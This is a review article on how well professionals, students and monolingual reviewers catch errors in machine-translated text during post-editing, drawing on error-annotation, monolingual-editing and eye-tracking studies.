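# Can non-experts catch subtle errors in machine-suggested text? Evidence from translation post-editing

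## What does a post-editor do, and how are missed errors counted?

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, and post-editing is correcting the software's output so that people can use it. The text to translate is the source text, and its translation is the target text. A post-editor also works with a third text, the machine's version, which ISO (2017), the international standards body, gives as the difference between post-editing and ordinary translation. ISO also separates full post-editing, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only at a text that readers can understand. An editor on a light job deliberately leaves clumsy style and even faulty grammar alone. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra (2021), in *A short guide to post-editing*, call this the greatest challenge of light work for most professionals. A fault left in the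 text therefore counts as missed only if the job required the editor to correct it.

People now approve a good deal of machine output that they could not have produced or judged alone, and often nobody knows how many errors they miss. Translation is a useful test of this oversight because somebody else can check the result. An official who reads no German cannot tell whether the German version of a regulation matches the English one, but a competent translator can check it after the official approves it and count the missed errors. Researchers can also give the same text to people who lack different skills and compare the errors each of them leaves in. Krings and Koby's *Repairing Texts* describes an early experiment of this sort, in which translators post-edited both with and without the source text. The experiment challenged the idea that firms could save money by giving the job to staff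 who knew only one language.

### Accuracy errors and fluency errors

*Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019) takes its examples from real jobs at the European Commission. In the sentence "There have to be breaks during the working day", the Commission's MT system translated "breaks" as *Brüche*, which means fractures. The corrected version uses *Pausen*. In another sentence, about an appointment made "on the proposal of President Juncker", the system wrote *zum Vorschlag* instead of *auf Vorschlag*, which gets the preposition wrong but doesn't change the meaning.

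*Brüche* is an accuracy error because its meaning differs from that of the source. *Zum Vorschlag* is a fluency error, a fault of grammar, spelling or style that a reader can see in the target text alone. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types*, Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two on the grounds that a checker must consider the source to assess accuracy but can assess fluency without knowing that the text is a translation.

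Readers can notice some accuracy errors without seeing the source. A German reader with no English will wonder about fractures in a working day and may well guess the cause. A subtle error leaves the text fluent and plausible, so a reader has to compare it with the source or use outside knowledge to find it. The Commission's files contain one in a heading that begins "Interest, scope, functions and purpose of Binding Valuation Information". The system translated "interest" as *Zinsen*, the interest that a bank charges. In a document about customs and valuation, a reader would be unlikely to question that word.

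How often each kind of error appears depends partly on the type of system. Statistical MT, the main kind until about 2016, used existing translations to calculate the most likely equivalents of words and phrases. According to Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra, it repeated its errors until someone retrained it, so post-editors could learn what to look for. Neural MT uses a single large network that builds the target sentence word by word, taking the context into account. Its output is smoother, and its errors of content are harder to see. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of general text to continue a passage, can also translate, and their errors do not fit one pattern. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had professional linguists score English–Russian translations from 2024. Claude 3.5 scored higher than the human translation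 on accuracy (82.4 against 80.8 out of 100) but much lower on fluency (78.8 against 87.1), while GPT-4 scored lower on both. The study covers one language pair and one human version, so it is thin evidence about language models in general, but it does show that a system can preserve meaning better than a translator and still write less natural prose.

### Four skills that a reviewer may lack

To catch every error in the examples above, a reviewer would need to read the source language, know the target language well, understand the subject and have some practice in reviewing. Monolingual post-editors work without the source text or cannot read it. A German speaker in this position can correct *zum Vorschlag* but has no firm reason to object to *Zinsen*. A reviewer who doesn't know German may fully understand the English heading and still see nothing wrong in the translation.

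The same heading shows that post-editors need subject knowledge as well as language skill. The Commission's post-editor replaced *Zinsen* with *Interesse*, which removed the reference to bank interest but was still the wrong word, and translated "Binding Valuation Information" with a compound that means roughly "information on the determination of value". A second translator, who checked the first one's work, changed the opening word to *Relevanz* and put in *Zollwertauskünfte*, a term that refers specifically to customs value. Choosing that term requires familiarity with customs law, or at least with the Commission's vocabulary for it, and better German would not have been enough.

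Practice in reviewing is the least visible of the four. A bilingual customs lawyer may never have compared two texts line by line, and may not know where MT systems tend to make errors or when to leave a sentence unchanged.

A non-expert is a reviewer who lacks at least one of these skills, but studies apply this and similar terms to different kinds of people. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared researchers in language technology, who were mostly correcting French translations of their own abstracts, with a group of translators, linguists and translation students. The researchers knew the subject but lacked translation expertise, while the second group had translation expertise but lacked knowledge of the subject. Popov and colleagues hired a comparison group of native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not require a degree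 or any experience in translation. Translation students usually know both languages but lack practice. A figure for one of these groups is weak evidence about the others, and even weaker evidence about people who cannot read the source text.

### Errors left after review

For any passage there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the machine's wording was right and whether the reviewer changed it.

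| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's wording is wrong | Error fixed | Error missed |
| Machine's wording is right | Correct text changed | Correct text left alone |

Minder and colleagues use five outcome labels, because a reviewer can notice an error but replace it with another one, and a change to correct text may be a harmless variant or a new mistake. Both kinds of change to correct text count as over-editing, but only new mistakes make the translation worse. Outcome names also vary between studies. Vardaro and colleagues call a missed error a "false positive" and a needless change a "false negative", the opposite of what most readers would expect.

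The number of errors in the final text follows from three quantities:

errors left = E(1 − c) + I

E is the number of errors in the machine's text, c is the correction rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer correctly fixes), and I is the number of errors that the reviewer adds. In a hypothetical case where E = 20, c = 0.7 and I = 3, the reviewer fixes 14 errors, fails to fix 6 and adds 3, so the final text has 9 errors. A botched repair counts as one of the 6, because c includes only correct fixes.

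The correction rate c is not enough to show whether a review improved the text, because it leaves out the errors the reviewer introduced. Somebody who rewrites every sentence will fix many of the errors but also add many new ones. Review improves a text only if cE is larger than I, and this condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose a better system makes four errors where the old one made twenty, and the same reviewer again fixes 70% and adds three. The final text has 4.2 errors on average, slightly more than it had before the review. A reviewer who finds less to correct may also introduce fewer errors, so there is no reason to assume that I stays at three.

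The formula also counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. Most researchers classify and weight errors with some version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that Lommel and colleagues set out as a tree of more than a hundred error types. Its main branches include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, and researchers are meant to pick only the types they need. Each error then gets a severity level. In the scheme that Minder and colleagues apply, a neutral error scores 0 (a better wording exists, but this one is not really wrong), a minor error 1, a major error 5, and a critical error, which makes the content completely false or unusable, 25. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a simpler method, and its instructions to annotators have only two levels. An error is minor if the wording could be better or more natural, and major if it seriously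 changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable.

Minder and colleagues give the scorecard for one machine translation of a 147-word source text. It has sixteen minor errors at one point each and five major errors at five points each, for a total of 41 penalty points, or 27.9 per hundred words. They subtract this from 100 to get a quality score of 72.1. A reviewer who fixed all the minor errors and none of the major ones would have a correction rate, c, of 76%, but 61% of the penalty points would still be in the text. For subtle errors of meaning, it is therefore safer to calculate c separately for each severity level, or at least for accuracy and fluency errors.

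Popov and colleagues consider two severity levels too coarse for good modern translations and use five. They also complain that MQM's categories overlap, which forces annotators to make arbitrary choices. Even so, the broad division between errors of meaning and errors of form seems to matter. In their data, errors of meaning were about half as frequent (1.56 against 3.00 per segment, which is roughly a paragraph) but more serious, with an average severity of 3.9 against 2.7 on the five-point scale.

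### Naturally occurring errors and planted errors

To fill in the formula, researchers need to know which errors the machine's text contained. One way is to have skilled annotators mark every error in an unaltered machine translation. Minder and colleagues aligned the source, the machine translation and the post-edited version sentence by sentence, then labelled the errors in both translations and what each editor had done about the machine's errors. The advantage of this method is that it captures the errors the system really makes, in their real proportions, and also counts the errors that editors add.

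Its weakness is that E depends heavily on who marks the errors. Popov and colleagues gave thirteen professional translators translations from WMT, the annual conference that compares MT systems. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors in it. In the standard WMT annotation of the same translations, the median time was 34 seconds and the average was 0.65 errors. The translators also followed a different protocol, so skill and time don't explain the whole gap. But the comparison group, which didn't require translation training, used practically the same protocol as the WMT annotators, spent about two and a half minutes per segment, and still marked an average of 3.34 errors. The professionals also marked 90% of what the WMT annotators had marked, so they weren't simply finding different errors.

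Experienced annotators miss errors too. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators who regularly do this work to review their own earlier error marks. The translators deleted about a tenth of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. In another test, the researchers mixed false error marks with genuine ones to see whether annotators would accept whatever was already marked. Annotators removed most of the false marks but kept 13% unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one person kept 79%. The annotators who establish the true error count are therefore prone, to some degree, to the same failings as the people whose work they assess.

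Undercounting E can distort the correction rate considerably. In the invented case above, suppose a second check finds six more errors in the machine's text, bringing the total from 20 to 26. If the reviewer fixed none of the six, c falls from 0.70 to 0.54 and the number of errors left rises from nine to fifteen. If the reviewer fixed all six, c rises to 0.77. The first outcome seems more likely for subtle errors, because the reviewer will often have missed what the annotator missed. Published correction rates from annotated texts are therefore probably somewhat too high.

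Some studies skip separate annotation and count whatever professional editors changed as an error. Vardaro and colleagues did this in a survey of the Commission's files, and they state that this method leaves out errors the editors overlooked. It also counts changes made only out of preference as errors. Such a survey can show which kinds of wording editors change most, but not how often they miss errors.

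Experimenters can instead put errors into a text, or leave them there, so that they know in advance what the errors are. For an eye-tracking experiment with the Commission's translators, Vardaro and colleagues took machine-translated sentences, left one of the system's own errors in each and corrected the rest. They also made a fully correct version of every sentence, and each participant saw one version or the other. This method makes misses easy to identify and gives everybody the same errors, and researchers can use the correct versions to measure how often people change a word that was fine. The errors were also less artificial than invented ones, because they came from a real system.

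Planted errors can't be used to estimate how many errors ordinary output contains, because the experimenters choose the number. The setting may also change how reviewers behave. The Commission's translators knew they were in an experiment, worked on separate sentences instead of whole documents, and could not look anything up. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. One of the "wrong" words was *Umsetzung*, where the correct version had *Durchführung*; both mean "implementation", and the objection was to the register. A translator who let *Umsetzung* stand may not have overlooked anything. A correction rate for planted errors can be put into the formula with an E from annotated text only if the two sets of errors are similar in type and difficulty.

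## What can a reviewer catch without reading the source text?

A reviewer who cannot read the source language has only the machine's translation and their own knowledge to work with, which is not enough to catch some errors, however careful the reviewer is. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found an example in an English travel review. The traveller wrote that a mountain ridge was steep, but in the Portuguese machine translation it was "incredible". If another traveller had written that the ridge was incredible, a correct translation would have contained the same Portuguese sentence. A reviewer who sees only the Portuguese has the same evidence in both cases, and could approve one and reject the other only by luck.

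Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that accuracy is a relation between two texts, so a reader with only one of them may have no way to detect that a translation is inaccurate. They point out that this applies to invented details as well as wrong words. For example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" doesn't specify whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's may read well, and only someone who can read the English can tell that the machine added that detail.

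Being more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the sentence about the incredible ridge appears in a hundred translated reviews and is wrong in four. A reviewer who approves them all is right 96 times but misses every error, while one who rejects them all catches the four errors but throws out 96 good sentences. Nothing in the Portuguese helps the reviewer pick out the four, and even a reviewer who was shown them would not know that the right word was "steep". Better MT makes approving everything more sensible because there are fewer errors, but the reviewer still misses all those that remain.

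The argument covers only errors that are consistent with everything else the reviewer can see and knows. A reviewer can't detect an error without the source if some plausible source text would make the whole translation correct. Many errors don't meet that condition, so reviewers without the source can do much better than the ridge example suggests.

### Clues in the target text

Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, asked 48 translation students in Finland to correct Finnish machine translations of two English articles, on telephones and insects, without seeing the English. The simplest clue to an error was bad grammar. In a sentence about a spider that turned out to be quite common, the adjective for "common" was wrongly plural, and eleven of the twelve students who had that version corrected it.

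Context and general knowledge helped with harder cases. One sentence was about factory workers revolting over a ban on mobile phones. It contained five errors, including an untranslated English word and a phrase in which the director tried to stop the phones themselves from entering the factory floor. All twelve students got the meaning right, because such a dispute is easy to imagine. In another sentence, a scientist wanted to give newly found insects a "proper noun", where the English had "a proper name", meaning a Latin one. Most people know that species have Latin names, and ten of eleven students corrected the sentence.

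A second MT system translated the same sentence with eleven errors instead of three, and only one student in twelve recovered its meaning. Garbled wording shows readers that something is wrong, but a badly garbled sentence may no longer contain the information they need to repair it. The sentences that nearly everyone got wrong averaged 7.6 errors, against 2.6 in the easiest ones, and were almost twice as long.

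Other sentences failed because of a single phrase. The article about insects mentioned a period of a decade and a half, which one system translated as "quite a decade". Nine of eleven students edited the sentence, for instance by deleting "quite a", but nobody guessed that the length of time was wrong. Deleting those words left the period at ten years instead of fifteen and removed the only sign of the mistake. The article about telephones reported research showing that people given unlimited cheap or free calls did not make many more of them. The translation lost most of this and described what happens "when people are called". Seven of the twelve students marked the sentence as unintelligible and five tried to fix it, but none of them changed "people are called", which seemed to fit.

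### How much of the meaning readers recover

The idea of post-editing without the source text is almost as old as machine translation. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, traces it to Edmundson and Hayes, who assumed in 1958 that a post-editor could work from the machine's output and a code giving the grammar of each word. Koponen also reports that, in the experiment in Krings and Koby's book, post-editors without the source corrected 79% of the errors. They corrected more than 90% of errors in word order, punctuation and style, but only 54% of those where the machine had used the wrong part of speech.

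The correction rate was 79%, but according to Krings the remaining errors seriously altered the meaning of the sentences. The participants were translators, whereas firms had hoped to use cheaper monolingual staff. Krings found that they worked slightly faster without the source than with it, but still rejected the practice because of the quality of the results.

Callison-Burch returned to the idea in 2005, when he entered translations edited in this way in a US government evaluation of MT systems. Koehn (2010) reports in *Enabling Monolingual Translators* that nobody properly evaluated their quality. Callison-Burch and colleagues later used monolingual editing to compare MT systems, reasoning that a reader can restore only the meaning that the system conveyed. In their 2010 results, as summarised by Koponen, the share of correct sentences ranged from under 10% in the worst case to 80% in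 the best. No single figure can therefore describe what monolingual reviewers can do, because so much depends on the translation they start from.

Koehn's own experiment is the best known. He gave ten students at the University of Edinburgh eight short news stories, four in Arabic and four in Chinese. None of the students knew either language, so although they could see the original on the screen, they could make out little beyond punctuation and the length of words. They edited the machine's output for all eight stories, and for half of them they also had translation options (alternative translations of each word or phrase) and suggestions for completing the sentence. On average they got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right. The options made practically no difference for Arabic (34% with them and 35% without) and may have helped a little with Chinese (30% with them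 and 26% without).

These percentages depend heavily on how Koehn defined a correct sentence. His judges compared each sentence with one professional reference translation, shown in context, and marked the sentence correct or incorrect. A correct sentence had to be fluent and have the same meaning as the reference. Other professional translations of the same stories passed only 61% of the time for Arabic and 66% for Chinese. All three judges who looked at "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead" rejected it, although the reference translation differed only in having torrential rains that "hit" the region. The comparison with professionals is therefore more informative than the raw scores. The students got a little over half as many Arabic sentences right as the professionals did, and somewhat under half as many Chinese ones.

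Three of the students did much better than that, scoring between 48% and 50% on the Arabic stories, about the same as the weakest of the three professionals, who scored 49%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about ten points. Results also varied by story. Students who had only the machine's output got 45% of sentences right on a story about the Iraqi prime minister, compared with 50% for the professionals, but only 10% on a story about a suspicious car in Britain, where the professionals got 60%.

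Koehn attributes these differences to effort, command of English and knowledge of the subject. In a story about football, the machine had reduced the name of the goalkeeper Keller to "kai" and scrambled the rest of the sentence. One student still worked out that the next match would probably be the last of the tournament for both Keller and the US team. Another, given the same words, wrote that the United States and Colombia were in some kind of final. Schwartz's later case of a subject expert who could not read the source also suggests that knowing the field helps a great deal. The near-tie on the Iraqi story may also have come about partly because the professionals had their lowest score there.

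The students could not correct certain names and numbers, however skilled they were or however hard they tried. The machine translated the name of an American spokesman, Johndroe, as "Strong Zhuo". The students had no way to work out the right name from that, so they wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo".

Koehn's single verdict doesn't distinguish wrong meaning from clumsy English. Koponen and Salmi judged the two separately, and found the right meaning in 49.8% of the sentences their students had edited. People usually quote this figure, but it includes sentences whose meaning was already right in the machine translation and leaves out those the students gave up on. The counts in the article allow a stricter calculation. If each student's handling of each sentence counts as one case, the machine translation had the wrong meaning in 1,082 cases, excluding eleven in which the student did nothing.

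| What the student did with a sentence whose meaning was wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the right meaning | 303 | 28% |
| Edited the sentence but left it with a wrong meaning | 460 | 43% |
| Marked it as unintelligible | 310 | 29% |
| Marked it as needing no correction | 9 | 1% |

The correction rate for meaning, counted by sentence, was thus 28%, far below the 49.8%. But the students hardly ever said a wrong sentence was fine. They could usually tell that something was wrong, as one would expect when nearly three quarters of the machine's sentences had both the language and the meaning wrong. If the aim is oversight, the 310 sentences marked as unintelligible are a partial success, because someone who reads English can then check them. The real problem is the 460 sentences that students edited and passed on with a wrong meaning, because the next reader would have no particular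 reason to doubt them.

### Editing with and without the source

These figures don't directly measure how much the missing source text matters, because a bilingual reviewer would miss some errors too. *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) compared post-editing with and without the source. Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students all worked on the same six short English texts. Each person translated two into German from scratch, post-edited two with the source and post-edited two without it. The texts rotated among the tasks, so differences in difficulty should even out. Nitzke then counted surface mistakes, which a reader can see in the German, and content mistakes, which can be found only by comparing the German with the English.

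| Average mistakes per text | Translated from scratch | Post-edited with source | Post-edited without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mistakes | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Content mistakes | 0.61 | 0.30 | 2.23 |

The participants left more than seven times as many content mistakes without the source text as with it, in texts of only 100 to 148 words. Their German was no worse without the source, and perhaps slightly better. A client who judged the translations by how they read would have had no reason to prefer the ones checked against the English.

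Some of the mistakes were serious. According to one source text, the Sudanese government included a minister whom the International Criminal Court had charged with crimes against humanity. In one edited version, the court had invited the government to a ministerial meeting on human rights violations. The participant had evidently built the most reasonable story they could from the machine's muddled words. Another participant was less successful at this and left tourist guides and office workers in a passage about hunter-gatherers, where the English had full-time leaders and bureaucrats.

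Nitzke found no relationship between participants' experience as translators and the number of content mistakes they left. This supports the argument from missing information, because experience cannot supply a fact that the text does not contain. Nitzke suggests that the task may also have been new to everyone. The participants could search the internet, but in about half of the sessions they looked nothing up, and some of those who did search machine-translated the German back into English as a substitute for the source. The professionals seem to have sensed the problem. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their satisfaction at −0.68 for the texts they edited without the source and 0.18 for those they edited with it. The students rated their satisfaction with the texts they edited without the source at 0.08.

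A smaller study had similar results in German but not in French. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, recruited four German-speaking and four French-speaking volunteers from user forums for Norton security software to edit translations of English forum posts. Evaluators scored each segment for fluency, comprehensibility and fidelity to the original, before and after editing. In German, fidelity improved in 43% of segments when the volunteers worked without the source and in 56% when they had it, while fluency improved about as often either way (67% and 70%). In French, fidelity improved about as often without the source (67%) as with it (64%).

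Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the French volunteers may have known the products better, or may have had too little English for the source to help much. Both results should also be read cautiously, because the volunteers edited different posts in the two conditions, and one of the evaluators ran the study and knew which condition each text came from. Nitzke's study rotated the texts, so its comparison is firmer.

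The forum study contains a clear example of a convincing but wrong repair. A user had written "Thats what I was after", and the German translation broke off without a verb. One volunteer completed it as "That's what I thought at least", which got full marks for fluency and comprehensibility and zero for fidelity. Volunteers had been instructed to make the text clearer according to how they interpreted it, and an editor who does this will sometimes replace an obvious gap with a subtle error.

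Reviewers may have the source text on the screen but be unable to use it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages with English translations, some of which contained planted errors. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed fluency errors but not accuracy errors. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not rate any of the faulty translations as worse than the correct ones, even when the fault was visible in the English, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase".

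That last result is surprising, because other English speakers had spotted these faults when the researchers tested the material. Xiao and colleagues think that people who know no Spanish lack any strategy for judging a translation and so don't really try. But the group was small, and the researchers split it among three types of error, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, clues in the target text help only readers who are looking for them. Koponen and Salmi's students were told to correct the text, whereas the museum visitors were just trying to find the right picture.

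Even people who can read the source may struggle to check a translation against it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 306 people rated translations shown side by side with the source. For simple stories, participants gave higher ratings to translations that kept more of the original content. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, their ratings did not differ reliably between such translations and easier-to-read ones that had lost more content.

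### What remains when the translation reads well

The editing experiments all used older technology. Koehn's students and the Norton volunteers worked on statistical output, Nitzke's participants used the 2012 version of Google Translate, which was also statistical, and half of Koponen and Salmi's material came from a system based on hand-written rules. Errors in such translations were often visible without the source text, which is why the Finnish students could mark so many sentences as unintelligible. Errors in neural translations are harder to spot this way, so the old results probably overstate the share a reader would notice today. They may also underestimate the quality of the finished text, because neural systems make fewer errors.

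Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, measured how many errors of meaning in neural machine translation can be noticed without the source text. Her annotators, researchers and students in computational linguistics, read film and product reviews that online systems had translated from English into Croatian and Serbian. They first marked everything they found hard to understand, without seeing the English. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked the places where the meaning had changed.

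In the first round, the readers marked 45% of the words with a serious error of meaning as incomprehensible and another 25% as slightly difficult. They had no trouble with the remaining 30%. They also failed to notice about 70% of omissions. A reviewer without the source who checked only the words marked incomprehensible would have looked into fewer than half of the serious errors, and would still have had to guess the right wording. They would also have wasted effort, since 35% of the words marked incomprehensible were correct translations. All of Popović's readers knew English well, which may have helped them guess the English wording behind an odd phrase. Readers with no English would probably have noticed less.

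Ordinary users may not mind errors they can't see. In their pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that people reacted more strongly to fluency errors than to accuracy errors, and warned that users implicitly trust translations that read well.

Picinini and Castilho reach a much more hopeful conclusion from more recent systems. They had four professional translators mark errors in Brazilian Portuguese versions of travel reviews and eBay help pages, first without the English and a week later with it. The average counts were close. In one set of texts, the translators marked 24 errors each without the source and 29 with it. In another, they marked 43 in both rounds for Microsoft's system, and 15 without the source and 13 with it for DeepL's. Picinini and Castilho also classified 325 of 333 reported errors (98%) as detectable from the Portuguese alone.

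This figure and Popović's 45% can both be right because they measure different things. Popović recorded what readers noticed before they saw the source, while Picinini and Castilho decided afterwards which errors a reader could have noticed. Individual translators often noticed different things in the two rounds. One marked 6 errors in the first set without the English and 17 with it, and the number of major errors rose from 2 to 9. Another marked 29 errors in the Microsoft translations without the English and 13 with it, which suggests that many of the first marks were false alarms. When some people mark too few errors without the source and others mark too many, the averages for the two rounds can be similar even though each person's marks changed.

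The 98% figure also has other problems. Each translator marked only about 80 errors per round, so the 333 must include the same errors several times. An obvious mistake that all four translators reported would count four times as much as a hidden one that only one translator caught. The translators also knew English and eBay's business. When they saw a help page on how to buy as a *hóspede*, a hotel guest, they could work back to the English word "guest" and see what had gone wrong. A Portuguese speaker with no English might find the word strange without being able to say what should replace it.

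None of this need matter much for comparing MT systems, which is Picinini and Castilho's purpose. The translators preferred DeepL both with and without the source, and a few hidden errors would not have changed that. Hidden errors matter more to someone who has to approve a particular page, because six of the eight that Picinini and Castilho classified as undetectable were major. One example comes from a help page about buying on eBay. According to the English text, people can usually buy cheaper items without an account but need one to bid in an auction. The machine left out the sentence about auctions, and the Portuguese page read perfectly well without it.

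## How many errors do trained translators and students miss?

A reader who compared that eBay page with the English would have a good chance of noticing the missing sentence. But even professional translators miss errors when they have both texts in front of them. The number they miss is a useful benchmark because they know both languages, have practice in reviewing and often know the subject. Someone who lacks one of these skills is unlikely to do better at the same task.

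### Thirty professionals at the European Commission

The clearest figures come from the eye-tracking experiment that Vardaro and colleagues ran in Brussels and Luxembourg with thirty translators from the German department of the Commission's translation service. The 27 who gave details about themselves were 45 on average and spent about 22 hours a week translating into their first language, which was German for nearly all of them. They were used to the Commission's texts and to its neural MT system.

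The full set had 99 sentences in eleven blocks of nine. Most sentences contained one error or none, and a few fillers contained several. The translators saw each sentence together with the English and knew that some were already correct. The researchers told them to produce text of publishable quality and suggested seven to nine minutes per block, or at most a minute per sentence. The translators had no reference works.

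| Kind of error | Errors shown | Corrected | Missed | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation or wrong term | 311 | 230 | 81 | 74.0% |
| Wrong function word (such as a preposition) | 283 | 123 | 160 | 43.5% |
| Style | 606 | 109 | 497 | 18.0% |
| All | 1,200 | 462 | 738 | 38.5% |

The 738 misses are the cases that Vardaro and colleagues label "false positives".

The overall rate of 38.5% greatly understates how well the translators did, since half the errors were matters of style. Without the style errors, the same translators' rate rises to 59%. The researchers included so many style errors because they expected translators to correct few of them and needed enough corrected ones to analyse the eye movements.

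Many of the style errors, like *Umsetzung* for "implementation", were also hardly errors. The translators changed 18.0% of the supposedly wrong style words and 18.4% of the supposedly right ones, so they showed no shared preference for the official version. The 497 uncorrected style errors are therefore poor evidence that anyone overlooked anything.

The result for function words is harder to explain. Errors like *zum Vorschlag* are visible in the German alone, yet the translators corrected fewer than half of them. The translators may have overlooked these errors, since function words are short and the participants spent less time on them than on words in the mistranslation category. Some of the official corrections may also have been matters of preference.

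The 74% matters most for oversight because it covers the errors most likely to mislead somebody who relies on the document, and these are less a matter of taste than the others. Each translator saw about ten of them and left two or three uncorrected. At that rate, a reviewer whose document contains three such errors has about a 40% chance of catching them all, assuming that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

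At the Commission, a second translator revises every post-edited text. If the second translator also corrected 74% of the mistranslations the first one missed, about 7% of the original mistranslations would remain. The true figure is probably higher, because errors missed in one careful reading are likely to be harder to catch.

### What the 74% includes

Participants might have caught more errors under normal working conditions. A translator who doubts a customs term can usually look it up, and one working on a whole document can check how an earlier paragraph translates the same expression. Vardaro and colleagues also had to combine mistranslations and terminology errors into one category, because the lecturer who classified them was not an expert in EU terminology and found them hard to tell apart. Some of the terms participants left unchanged may have been defensible.

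In other ways the task was probably easier than real work. Participants normally had only one error to find in a sentence. More importantly, all the errors came from changes that the Commission's staff had made on the job. The 74% therefore covers only errors that at least one professional had already caught, and the rate for all mistranslations is probably lower.

The 74% can't be compared with the 79% that Krings found for translators working without the source, because those translators were correcting output from a much older system. *Empirical studies of revision*, a review of research on how people check translations, notes that machine output of that period contained many more glaring errors than human translation.

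Eye tracking showed that translators looked longer at the errors they corrected than other people looked at the correct word in the same place. The first fixation, when the eye first rests on a word, was about 16% longer for the error. Total viewing time was about 43% longer on the German word and 29% longer on the English source word. For style errors alone, the extra time on the English was too small to be reliable, as one would expect if catching them doesn't require comparison with the source.

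Vardaro and colleagues infer from the longer first fixations that experienced translators recognise errors largely automatically. But they left the 738 uncorrected errors out of the analysis and assumed that the translators hadn't noticed them. Some translators may have hesitated over a word and then accepted it. The difference matters for reducing misses, because telling reviewers to read more carefully can help only with errors they didn't notice. If they noticed a problem but accepted the machine's wording because they were unsure, they need better grounds for deciding, such as a reliable source for the right term.

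### How students differ from professionals

*Eye-tracking revision processes of translation students and professional translators* (Oster, Hansen-Schirra and colleagues, 2019) compared 23 professionals with 15 students. Both groups revised newspaper articles translated by people rather than machines. The translations contained 748 errors in all. Vardaro and colleagues, who summarize the results, report that the professionals corrected significantly more errors, but not how many more. They also report that the professionals worked faster, so haste can't explain why the students missed more.

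The two groups also used the source text differently. Students spent a long time reading it for every kind of error, including errors they could have corrected from the translation alone. Professionals read it for significantly longer only when the translation had the wrong meaning. They also reread the preceding sentences of the translation when something didn't fit the meaning or the line of thought, while students tended to do this for spelling mistakes, where context hardly helps. A reviewer therefore needs some skill in knowing when to consult the source text, as well as access to it.

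In that experiment, spelling errors affected the first fixation, whereas errors of meaning affected only later reading. But the Commission's translators looked longer at mistranslations from the first fixation, which surprised Vardaro and colleagues. One possible reason is that some mistranslations, like *Brüche*, look odd even without the English. If many of the 311 errors were of this sort, the 74% averages subtle errors with fairly obvious ones, and the rate for the subtle ones must be lower. Vardaro and colleagues propose separating errors that readers can spot in the German alone from those they can spot only by checking the source, but they don't give separate correction rates.

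Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, gave the Commission sentences to thirty translation students at the University of Mainz and compared them with the thirty professionals. The average age was 22 for the students and 46 for the professionals. 47% of the students had started learning a second language before age seven, compared with 12% of the professionals, so early contact with a second language can't explain any advantage the professionals had. Both groups also filled in a questionnaire designed to distinguish ordinary bilinguals, translation students and professional translators, and Schaeffer used the score to measure competence.

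Errors again drew longer first fixations than correct words, and the size of this effect did not vary reliably with competence. The time between first looking at an error and starting to type the correction did vary. More competent participants started typing sooner after a short first fixation than after a long one, while less competent participants showed the opposite pattern. Schaeffer's explanation is that experienced translators act on a faint sense that something is wrong but think again when that sense is strong, while beginners correct quickly only when it is strong.

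This explanation may not hold, because Vardaro and colleagues had reported that a longer first fixation led to a faster correction, the opposite pattern, in the same thirty professionals. But they print a negative coefficient beside a positive t-value, and since the two should always have the same sign, the disagreement may come from a misplaced minus. Both papers still suggest that correcting an error involves more than the first fixation, and Schaeffer's comparison suggests that experience affects the steps that follow.

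Schaeffer's results don't show whether students miss more errors, because he too analysed only the errors that people corrected. If there were ten mistranslations, a professional might correct seven and a student only the four most obvious. If both paused equally long at the errors they corrected, the analysis would show no difference in recognition, even though the student missed twice as many. The experiment must have produced the counts needed to compare the two groups directly on identical sentences, but Schaeffer's paper doesn't give them.

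### Effort and experience

Students may also find the same corrections more tiring or time-consuming. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort*, tested this with 13 professional translators and ten master's students at Ghent University. All were native speakers of Dutch, and the two groups scored almost the same on an English vocabulary test (88.3 and 88.0), so basic language skill probably does not explain any difference between them. Both groups post-edited newspaper passages that Google's statistical system had translated from English in 2014. The translations were poor by current standards, with at least one error in 60 of the 63 sentences.

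Experience made less difference than Daems and colleagues had expected. Worse translations took both groups longer and required more edits, and for most measures of effort they found no reliable difference between students and professionals. But students spent a larger share of their time pausing, and they seemed to think harder about changes of meaning. The more of these changes a sentence contained, the longer the students' average eye fixations became, while the professionals' stayed about the same. Daems and colleagues suggest that finding and solving such problems has become routine for professionals.

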